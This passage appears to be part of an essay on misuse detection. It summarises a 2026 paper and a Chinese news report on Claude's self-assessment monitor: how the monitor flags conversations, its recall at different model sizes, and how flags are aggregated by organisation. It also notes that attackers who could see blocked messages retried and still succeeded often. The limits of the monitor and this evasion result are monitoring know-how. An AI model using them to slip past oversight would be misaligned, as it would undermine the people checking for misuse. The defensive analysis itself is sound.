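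On live traffic, nobody knows in advance which harms are missing from the seeds. One way to find them is to run a second detector that doesn't depend on the same training data. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes such a detector at Anthropic. After Claude answers, the system adds a short instruction to assess the conversation. Claude states whether the request may be harmful, what kind of harm it involves, how urgently a person should review it and whether Claude refused, and gives a one-sentence explanation. The assessment takes little computation because Claude has already processed the conversation.

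Zhang and colleagues report that since June 2026, self-assessment has uncovered large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods had missed. Anthropic has also used self-assessment to improve its other classifiers. Conversations containing such misuse could supply the missing seeds, though a developer who wants to protect users' privacy might write new examples of the same harm instead of copying real ones.

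凤凰网's *每条聊天记录都要秘密过审！* (2026), a Chinese news account of the system, describes a customer who accounted for more than 100,000 serious violations involving child abuse, which Anthropic reported to the US authorities' clearing house for such cases. It also describes a group using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to automate romance scams, which the company found through self-assessment in September.

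According to the same account, Anthropic removed all examples of cyberattacks or of financial fraud from the training data for self-assessment, then measured recall on the missing category. This kind of test would be the most useful for synthetic data. Recall barely fell, and for fraud it stayed between 80% and more than 90%. This suggests that a capable model can recognise some harms without any seeds for them, but Claude had certainly encountered descriptions of fraud in its original training. A classifier with 300 million parameters has much less general knowledge, so Apple couldn't count on the same result. When Anthropic compared four model sizes, again according to 凤凰网, recall at a 1% false-positive rate ranged from about 16% for the smallest to 96% for the largest.

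Zhang and colleagues found that self-assessment on Claude Fable 5 flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger prompted classifier flagged, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false-positive rate of 1%. These figures measure agreement with another model, not recall of real harm. If both models miss a new kind of misuse, the score doesn't change. If self-assessment finds misuse that the stronger classifier missed, the comparison counts it as a false positive, even though finding such cases is one of the main reasons to use self-assessment.

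Because harmful conversations are rare, a false-positive rate of 1% would also be far too high for automatic blocking. Anthropic instead groups the flags by organisation every night, as 凤凰网 reports, and sends accounts with repeated serious flags to its safety team. This limits the effect of a single false alarm and makes a customer with 100,000 flags easy to spot. When Anthropic tested self-assessment as a live filter, attackers could see which messages it blocked and try again, and their success rate fell only from 79% to 54%.
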